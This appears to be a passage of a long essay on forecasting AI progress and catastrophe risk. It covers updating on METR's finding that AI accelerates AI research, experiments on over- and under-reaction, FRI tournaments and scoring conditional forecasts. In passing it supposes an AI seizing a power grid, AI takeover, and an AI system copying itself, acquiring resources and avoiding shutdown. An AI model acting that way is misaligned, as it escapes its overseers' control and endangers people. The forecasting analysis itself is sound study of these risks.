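|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| Medium | 400 | 3% | 12 | 30% |
| Slow | 500 | 0.6% | 3 | 7.5% |

Only 40 futures, or 4%, remain. The share with fast progress rises from a tenth to nearly two-thirds. The method requires no new assumptions and revises every input at once, which would be hard to do by hand.

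With the 1.7-fold speed-up as the only condition, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because most of the futures that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May and had climbed more steeply. If the extra speed rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled about every 3.3 months, and two further doublings would take 6.6 months. If it started at 0.1, it doubled about every 2.1 months, and two further doublings would take 4.3 months. The forecast depends on how fast the speed-up is growing as well as on its current level, and a single observation gives little information about growth.

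The group also tried several simpler extrapolations. "Research taste" in the table means skill at deciding which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, November condition only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
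| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In most of the surviving futures, AI's research taste was already high by September 2026, about equal to a median researcher's. The model also includes automation speeding up further progress, which the straight line does not. The last method gives the latest date even though it uses employees' own estimates, which may be too generous.

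After weighing all of this, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The simple methods partly serve as a catch-all, because they don't depend on the structure of the main model. But most of them extrapolate data from the same company, so their agreement calls for the same caution as the agreement in August.

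The forecasters then considered whether the model's inputs or its structure had been wrong. One of their leading explanations concerned AI coding that is already close to full automation. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Filtering should largely correct a wrong input, but if the structure was wrong, the surviving futures may have matched the observation for the wrong reasons.

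### Working backwards to the researchers

Another way to judge a surprising number is to ask what else would have to be true if it were correct. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) does this for METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If training compute isn't growing any faster, then the algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is

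√(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of 12.

Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. If acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though the company had said only that it might do so soon. The threshold requires progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause.

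This revision differed from the one Cotra had made in the spring, when the method still worked and only the trend had to be steeper. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours, with a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. That estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours), but the January forecast already looked too conservative. The November evidence concerned whether AI was driving its own development, which an ordinary trend line leaves out.

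Working backwards can also show that a number is too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. Tadepalli doubts the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep using the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, that implies that the best AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. This understates the gain over having no AI, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful research tool.

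Tadepalli also suggests faster growth in compute for experiments as a cause. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but not this. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more computers. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute halves the labour needed for a given rate of discovery, so nine times as much labour becomes 4.5 times. Tadepalli expects AI and the extra experiment compute to be about equally important. If they were, and together doubled the pace, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.4, which was much less unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model than 1.7.

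A jump in the pace of AI progress need not mean that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April of an acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models explain less of METR's result, because companies were already releasing them during its baseline period.

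### How far to trust the surviving futures

If an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, filtering discards more than 96% of the simulated futures. Running more simulations can increase the number that remain, but they will still come from the same unusual part of the model. Forecasters choose their inputs by thinking mainly about typical values, and futures in which several inputs are extreme at once hardly affected the results before the observation. Such a future may match the observation and still be implausible for reasons nobody considered. It would help to list the input values that the remaining futures share and ask whether anyone would have defended them in August.

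Filtering for 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose 20% of the simulated futures had a speed-up of about 1.2 in November and 4% had about 1.7. Suppose also that METR would have been five times as likely to reach its conclusions if the true speed-up was 1.7 as if it was 1.2. The odds of 1.7 against 1.2 are then 4 × 5 to 20 × 1, which is even. A forecaster who keeps only the futures with 1.7 is discarding the futures with 1.2, which are just as likely. They could instead weight each future by how well it fits the full range of METR's estimates.

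The redactions make this weighting harder because outsiders have to assess METR's judgement rather than the data. METR's uncertainty is some help, since its staff saw the hidden evidence and still wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. There was also some earlier warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed that document, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

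Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside a new model. A forecaster who needed a large revision in November had therefore missed or discounted the September estimate. Discounting it was defensible, because a company's claims about itself deserve less trust than an outside assessment. But for forecasters who did so, some of the surprise came from how little they trusted Anthropic's estimate, not from their model of AI.

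The evidence also comes from one company. This is a bigger problem for a forecast about the whole industry than for a forecast of when the *first* superhuman AI researcher will arrive, since only one developer has to build one. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind has largely caught up in public models, which is hard to explain if better internal models had given its rivals a decisive lead. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is also evidence against such a lead.

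Finally, the filter can't add anything the model lacks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides AI self-improvement into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson finds METR's report to be strong evidence that the first link is stronger than expected but only slight evidence about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress at several times today's pace. The report rules out only the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without more computing power. If the model is wrong about later shortages, even a future that matches November perfectly may run too fast afterwards.

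The same applies to the step from automated AI research to AI that can do all white-collar work. Some sceptics think that step depends on data from outside AI research, which a company can't collect just by having better researchers. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its results are little evidence about whether they are right. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 therefore has better support than the forecast that all white-collar work could be automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of even the first somewhat below 50%.

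A catch-all makes it possible to use the filtered result without relying on it completely. Nobody has published one for this model, but the figures from the start of this section fit its 4% well enough to serve as an illustration. Confidence in the model would fall from 90% to 55%. If the filtered model gives, say, an 80% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the catch-all gives 30%, the combined forecast is

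0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 30% = 57.5%

The end of February 2027 will also provide an early test of the filtered model, which gives about a 50% chance of the milestone by then with the November condition alone. If the catch-all gives 5% and the date passes without a superhuman AI researcher, confidence in the filtered model should fall from 55% to about 39%. The test is imperfect because the forecast assumes that nobody slows down on purpose, and Anthropic has since delayed its next training run. A company might also reach the milestone without announcing it.

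## How far forecasters move, and how far they should

After METR's report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher much sooner than they had in August. A revision that large may be right, but people also overreact to news. Forecasters can't work out from the rules of probability whether they tend to overreact. We need to look at the records of real forecasters, and at experiments in which the researchers know the correct update.

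### Small steps on geopolitical questions

The largest record comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament where Tetlock and his collaborators first identified superforecasters. From 2011 to 2015, its volunteers forecast world events, such as whether a head of state would lose office, and could revise their forecasts at any time until a question closed. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied forecasts by 515 of these volunteers, who worked alone, on 481 questions that typically stayed open for just under three months.

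The researchers measured how often each person revised a forecast and how far each revision moved it. Someone who starts at 25%, goes up to 45% and then drops to 9% has made updates of 20 and 36 points, an average of 28. The average volunteer moved 20 points at a time and made two forecasts per question, including the first, while superforecasters moved 11 points at a time and made about five forecasts.

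To see whether these habits predict accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues measured habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average Brier scores. This version of the score adds up the squared errors on both possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| | Infrequent updates | Frequent updates |
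|---|---|---|
| Large updates | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small updates | 0.394 | 0.292 |

To test whether forecasters should move less, the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates made the scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% made the scores 0.3% better. About 65% of the volunteers would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones.

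Small updates were mostly a sign that a person's first forecast was already more accurate than other people's and needed less correction. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than anyone else but improved as the question went on. An hour of training also led to smaller updates, which averaged 19 points among trained volunteers and 22 among the others. The training taught people to start from base rates (how often such things have happened before) and to combine several sources, but it never recommended small updates. Visiting the site only to re-enter an old forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

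Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where a single event often greatly changes the odds, as in a sports match or a drug trial. This warning may apply to AI forecasts, because a new model or a report like METR's can contain more information than months of ordinary news.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Nobody knows what the correct update was on any of the tournament's questions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes an experiment in which the correct update was simple to calculate. The 500 participants started with two equally likely possibilities, then saw a signal that pointed to the true one with a stated probability. If the signal was right 60% of the time, for example, the correct answer was a 60% chance that the possibility it pointed to was true. The experiment used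 16 signal strengths.

Participants moved too far after weak signals and not far enough after strong ones. The switch came at signals that are right 64% of the time, which is a Bayes factor of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. They treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The researchers summarise the pattern with a formula, in which strength is the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor:

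perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

In the running example, the forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. AI taking over most AI research has a Bayes factor of 3.35, and an AI system seizing a country's power grid has a Bayes factor of 19.

| Bayes factor | Correct new risk | New risk with the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| 1.8 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 3.35 | 15% | 13% |
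| 19 | 50% | 28% |

The participants started from 50%, not 5%, so the table shows the pattern of the error better than its size. After the power grid event, this forecaster would have raised their estimate of the risk more than fivefold and would feel that they had reacted dramatically, but the estimate would still be far too low.

People with money at stake make the same mistakes. Augenblick and colleagues studied bets on more than 20,000 sporting events and options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. They compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty fell, because the two should match on average (forecasters can check their own records in the same way). Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news carried little information, and too little when the outcome was close and the news was more informative. For the options, this switch came about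 two weeks before expiry.

A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 may not resolve for decades. Most AI news, such as a new benchmark record or a quarrel between companies, is weak evidence about it, so forecasters probably overreact to each item and underreact to the rare event with a large Bayes factor. The same pattern could explain why larger updates would have slightly improved the final forecasts in the Good Judgment data, even though most people's forecasts had fluctuated too much by another test.

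In another part of the experiment, participants could buy signals. They bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Someone who follows AI news every day but never reads a long technical assessment may be making a similar mistake. Participants made smaller errors in both directions as they gained experience. It should also help to write down how likely the news was in safe and in dangerous futures before deciding how far to move. The urge to revise is probably too strong if the resulting Bayes factor is below 2, and too weak if it is well above 2.

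### Supposing an event and learning of it

A conditional tree relies on people's ability to predict their own reactions. A forecaster who writes down 15% for the risk given E should put the risk at 15% on learning that E has happened, if they have learned nothing else relevant. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether people do this.

In one experiment, 60 Princeton students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a particular state in the 1992 presidential election. A third of them first saw the real result for another state on a website. Another third were only asked to suppose that result, and the rest had no information about a second state.

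| Group | Average estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 51% | 0.29 |
| Supposed the other result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Learned the other result | 64% | 0.18 |

The students who supposed a result barely moved, and they did no better than someone who says 50% every time. Students who learned the result were right to move, because 60% of the pairs of states had voted the same way. In two other experiments, students guessed one half of a card after seeing or supposing the other half. The two groups' average estimates were almost the same, but students who supposed were less accurate, missing the correct probability by 16 points in one experiment and 21 in the other, compared with 9 and 13 for students who had seen half the card.

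These groups had only 20 people each, while *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) had 150 in each of three groups. Participants saw the contents of two bags of coloured balls, and a computer then drew a ball from one of them. One group saw the ball's colour before estimating the probability that it came from each bag, and was off by 7.2 percentage points on average. A second group had to imagine that the ball was a certain colour, and was off by about 11 points. The third group considered both colours side by side and was off by about 9.6. The researchers had surveyed 38 academic economists beforehand, and only one expected considering both colours in advance to make people less accurate.

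All three groups underreacted. People who saw the ball behaved as if they had raised the Bayes factor to the power 0.76, and people who imagined one colour as if they had raised it to the power 0.63. A Bayes factor of 4 would count as 2.9 for the first group and 2.4 for the second. Considering both colours removed the extra error from imagining when the colours were equally informative, but had no effect otherwise. The branches of a tree are seldom equally informative. In the running example, E multiplies the odds by 3.35, while its absence only halves them.

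How much does this undermine conditional forecasts? If the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 applied to the running example, someone who had said 15% beforehand would say about 18% on learning of E:

3.35^(0.76/0.63) ≈ 4.3, which takes 5% to 18%

That is a tolerable error for a forecast of catastrophe. In the Clinton experiment, students who learned a result moved about six times as far as those who supposed it, which implies a much larger error. But this ratio is unreliable, because the second group's move was so small that it could have been chance.

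One case from AI points the other way. FRI's biosecurity experts raised their forecast of an epidemic fivefold when they supposed that AI had passed a virology test, but a different panel, surveyed after AI had passed it, gave the same figure as the experts' original forecast. A real event comes with details that may make it less alarming than the imagined one, so forecasters have to judge whether it is the event they had in mind. Participants in the bag experiment didn't have to make that judgment about the ball they saw.

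A written conditional is still the best starting point after an event, but the experiments suggest that if the event closely matches what the forecaster imagined, the conditional is more likely to be too close to the old forecast than too far from it. The experiments also give a reason to think that the value-of-information scores from FRI's surveys are too low, because those scores are based entirely on hypothetical events, and people who underestimate their reactions will underestimate how much they can learn from an indicator.

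### The 2022 tournament and the olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives the longest record of forecasts about AI. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered up to 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format, which was debate through written comments. One of them often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by the time it came.

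The question's format had a larger effect than the debate, at least on the public. In a separate survey, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. FRI hasn't shown that the format affects experts as much, and it probably doesn't. Even so, anyone comparing two forecasts of a very small risk should check that both questions used the same format before treating the difference as a change of mind.

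By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had given these probabilities to the results that AI in fact achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
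| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result was a 5.4-bit surprise for superforecasters and a 3.5-bit surprise for experts. Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters had expected it in 2035 and experts in 2030.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million. Predicting faster progress for every technology would therefore have made some of their forecasts worse.

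Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it didn't beat the rule either. The rule did well partly because many questions were about slow-changing quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

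Superforecasters predicted slower AI progress than AI experts did, and they also gave a lower median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 (0.38%, against 3% for the experts). The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest. Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress therefore don't show that they underestimated the risk too.

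This is weak evidence that no link exists. Only some of the questions concerned AI, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed so little in accuracy that a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed. For now, the record doesn't show which side is the better judge of catastrophe. Many more questions will resolve in 2030. In its summary of a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much being right about 2030 should increase our trust in someone's forecasts for 2100.

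### Eight weeks of argument

That follow-up study, FRI's adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023, gave participants a much better chance to persuade each other. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of the concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well.

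The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them later questioned specialists in three group sessions. Participants argued on an online platform for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise that person's view and then look for questions that might change their own. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

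The concerned group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even though their median rose, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

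The concerned group's median odds were multiplied by 0.75 and the sceptical group's by 1.2. Both shifts correspond to evidence about as strong as the weak signals in the laboratory. For the two medians to meet halfway, at about 1.8%, each group would have needed evidence with a Bayes factor of around 18.

Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the political and public reaction to GPT-4, and one of those three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

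Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, explores "the limits of adversarial collaboration", one of which is that the groups trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that a demonstration would move them. One of the best questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

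Each group also thought it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. That is reasonable, since when a well-informed colleague changes their mind, it suggests they have seen something important. But relying on peers could also make the whole group slow to update, if each member waits for the others to move first.

### Nine months of news

LEAP shows how forecasters reacted to events rather than to arguments. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

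| | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of the 264 panellists stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. One point on the scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so a panellist could change their view of AI a good deal and still count among the 74%. Among superforecasters, the level that most often got the highest probability rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

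Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which closed roughly half the gap between them. They had started lower, so they had further to rise. The 11% who lowered their forecasts are harder to interpret. Some must have had reasons, but others may have just answered differently on a different day, since few people remember what they said nine months earlier. Some of the 15% who raised their forecasts presumably also just answered differently on a different day. We can't know until 2040 whether the average change was large enough.

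For nearer questions we already have some answers. Todd scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
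| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the panel. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came somewhat closer. When the heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it generally took six to eighteen months.

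Not everyone was too slow, however. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, answered a survey about the coming year. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also close on RE-Bench (forecasting 1.1 against an actual 1.13), but too low on a computer-use test (60% against 73%) and a hacking test (62% against 82%). They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual figure. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so people who forecast AI's test scores well may still disagree about when it will match humans.

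### When small steps are right

The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project changed their forecasts in small steps, while most forecasters of AI should have made larger changes than they did. Small steps worked in the project because the first forecasts were good, which was often not true of forecasts about AI. A superforecaster who expected AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 was off by ten years and had less than three years to correct the forecast before it happened in 2025.

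Forecasters who move in small steps also need to move often. A forecast that starts at 50% and moves up or down ten points at a time, with equal chances, takes 25 moves on average to reach 0% or 100%. With one-point moves, it takes 2,500. Real forecasts don't move so regularly, but anyone whose updates are both small and rare will usually still be near the starting point when the question resolves. A LEAP panellist who answers the same question twice in nine months has to account for nine months of news in one update.

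Small updates are therefore justified for a forecaster who has done well on similar questions, reviews the forecast every week or two, and is reacting to news with a Bayes factor below about 2. A careful forecaster of catastrophe is in this position on most days, and the right update is often zero. A large update is justified when the forecast has not been revised for months, when it relied on an assumption that has turned out to be false, or when the forecaster's own estimates give a large Bayes factor.

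In that last case the forecaster should move all the way from 5% to 50%, even in a single day. Many people would feel foolish doing so and would settle for 20%. If 50% seems absurd, the forecaster should re-examine the two probabilities behind the Bayes factor rather than shrink the update and leave them unchanged. Shrinking everyone's updates in that way made the forecasts worse in the Good Judgment simulation.

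### Several surprises in the same direction

When surprises keep pointing in the same direction, the updates should get smaller. Suppose someone gives equal chances to a fast trend and a slow one, and each quarter brings a result that is twice as likely if the trend is fast. Their probability of the fast trend should rise from 50% to about 67% after the first quarter, 80% after the second and 89% after the third.

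| Fast results so far | Chance of the fast trend | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 67% | 17 points |
| 2 | 80% | 13 points |
| 3 | 89% | 9 points |
| 4 | 94% | 5 points |

Each fast result is less surprising than the one before, because the forecaster has already moved towards expecting it. By the fourth, the forecaster has little left to learn about which of the two trends is right. Todd at first forecast midway between two such trends. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and found that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

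If the surprises stay as large, the forecaster is probably choosing between the wrong possibilities. A forecaster whose fastest trend is still too slow can put 100% on it and be surprised again next quarter. The forecaster needs to add a faster trend, or widen the catch-all to cover faster trends. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, in April, August and November, and its model had almost ruled out the surprise behind the November change.

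Missed forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks in the same year may be little more than one surprise, since a better model raises all three scores. The olympiad gold and the Navier–Stokes proof are better evidence of a lasting bias, because they came 14 months apart and forecasters had time to adjust in between. LEAP's panel began answering the Millennium question about a month after the olympiad result, and the median expert still gave a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

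Forecasters should correct only the kind of forecast they got wrong. Forecasts of AI's capabilities and revenue have mostly been too low. But Todd and most other forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and the survey's forecast of public concern was too high. Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100. A forecaster who has underestimated capabilities for years should raise the chance of rapid progress and recalculate the rest from the tree. Raising that chance from 23% to 43%, with LEAP's median risks of 2% and 10%, increases the risk of catastrophe from 3.8% to 5.4%. Doubling the risk of catastrophe because progress has been twice as fast as expected would need a separate argument.

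## Scoring the revised forecast and keeping it current

A forecaster who raises the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 15% after an event may have to wait decades to learn whether the change was right. Many conditional forecasts can never be scored, because their condition doesn't happen. Suppose the 15% applies only if AI has taken over most AI research by 2030. If it hasn't, nobody will learn whether 15% was a good forecast. That branch is then *void*, and only the forecast for the branch where AI hasn't taken over can still be scored.

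### How platforms score a conditional forecast

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if the search engine Bing reached 5% of its market by March 2024, and at 44% if it didn't. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast, as it would an ordinary one.

This rule rewards honesty, because forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating a branch. But it gives them little reason to work hard on an unlikely branch. On average, misstating a probability worsens the Brier score by the square of the error. Event D, the seizure of a power grid, has a 0.1% chance of happening and would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. A forecaster who carelessly writes 20% instead of 50% worsens their expected score by 0.09 if D happens, but by only 0.00009 overall.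 An error of one percentage point on an ordinary question worsens it slightly more.

A record of such forecasts also builds up slowly. Metaculus' series based on the study by McCaslin and colleagues has four conditional pairs and an end date of 1 July 2100. Only one forecast in each pair will be scored, and if the extinction question resolves yes, few people will be alive to use the scores. Forecasters can get feedback sooner by practising on conditions that resolve soon and have roughly even odds. Getting 50 scores on the "if yes" side takes about 100 pairs when the conditions have a 50% chance, and about 1,000 when they have a 5% chance. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament of conditional pairs, ran from October 2023 to December 2024. Doing well in it would be some evidence of skill with conditionals, though only over a year or so.

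*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), FRI's benchmark for AI forecasters, originally avoided void branches by pairing events in half of its 1,000 questions and asking for the probability of every combination. In the running example, the answers would be 3% for both AI taking over research and a catastrophe, 17% for AI taking over research alone, 2% for a catastrophe alone and 78% for neither. Dividing 3% by the 20% total chance of AI taking over research gives back the 15% conditional forecast, and all four answers can be scored whatever happens. However, a bad conditional forecast barely changes the answers. Someone who believed 25% instead of 15% would change two of them by two points each. The researchers left these questions out of the human survey to save expensive forecasters' time, so the survey doesn't show whether people or AI systems handle conditionals better.

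### Prices on unlikely conditions

In a conditional prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if the outcome happens. If the condition isn't met, the market cancels the trades and refunds everyone.

Suppose a condition has a 1% chance of happening, and a trader knows that a share priced at 30 cents is worth 50. If the condition happens, the trader expects to make 20 cents on 30, or 67%. But there is a 99% chance of getting the money back with no profit, so the expected return is 0.67%. If the market takes a year to settle, a savings account paying 4% earns six times as much, so the trader will leave the price alone even though it is 20 points too low. If the condition had a 20% chance, the expected return would be 13%, and somebody would probably correct the price.

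Prices on unlikely branches tend to rest on few trades, so they may be months old or set by one mistaken trader. Before using such a price, a forecaster should check how much money has changed hands and when. On Metaculus, where forecasters don't stake money, a histogram for each branch shows how many people answered and how far they disagree.

Dividing one ordinary market price by another gives an imprecise conditional probability when the prices are low. If a share in "E happens" costs 2 cents and a share in "E and U both happen" costs 1 cent, the implied probability of U given E is 50%. But if both prices are right only to the nearest cent, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Even in a busy market, this method gives the probability of U given E, not the effect on U of making E happen.

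### An audit and a log

Several checks don't have to wait for the final outcome.

| What to check | When |
|---|---|
| Whether the branches average to the headline forecast | At once |
| Whether the forecast moved as planned | When an indicator resolves |
| Whether forecasts move too much or too little | After a few dozen resolved questions |
| Whether the forecast of catastrophe was accurate | 2100, if ever |

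The averaging check is most useful just after a revision, because people change the headline number and forget to update the rest of the tree. Suppose alarming news leads our forecaster to raise the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 8%, while the branches stay at 15% and 2.5%. For those numbers to average to 8%, the chance of AI taking over AI research must have risen from 20% to 44%. If the forecaster doesn't believe that, either the 8% is too high or one of the branches has to change. A forecast can pass this check and still be inaccurate, since someone who answers 50% to every question would pass.

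To compare plans with reactions, a forecaster needs a dated log with one entry written before the indicator resolves and one written after. Here is an invented example.

| | Before, 1 March | After, 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research | 20% | Happened |
| Risk of catastrophe | 5%, rising to 15% if it happens | 9% |
| Bayes factor | 3.35 | 1.9 |
| Reason | Less time for safety work | Developers kept outside inspectors |

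On the logarithmic scale, this forecaster updated about half as much as planned. One such gap may be reasonable, and the reason given here is specific enough for someone else to judge. If the gap recurs across many entries, either the planned updates are too large or the forecaster keeps hesitating to make them in full. The experiments on supposing and learning suggest that people more naturally show the opposite gap, updating more after real events than after imagined ones.

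The log needs entries for deadlines that pass without an event as well as for events, or the forecaster can't tell whether changes to the forecast average roughly zero.

### The movement test

The log also provides the data for a test from Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

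The proof takes two lines. Let p be today's forecast and p′ tomorrow's. A rational forecaster's p′ averages to p, so

average movement = average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

average fall in uncertainty = (p − p²) − average of (p′ − p′²) = average of p′² − p²

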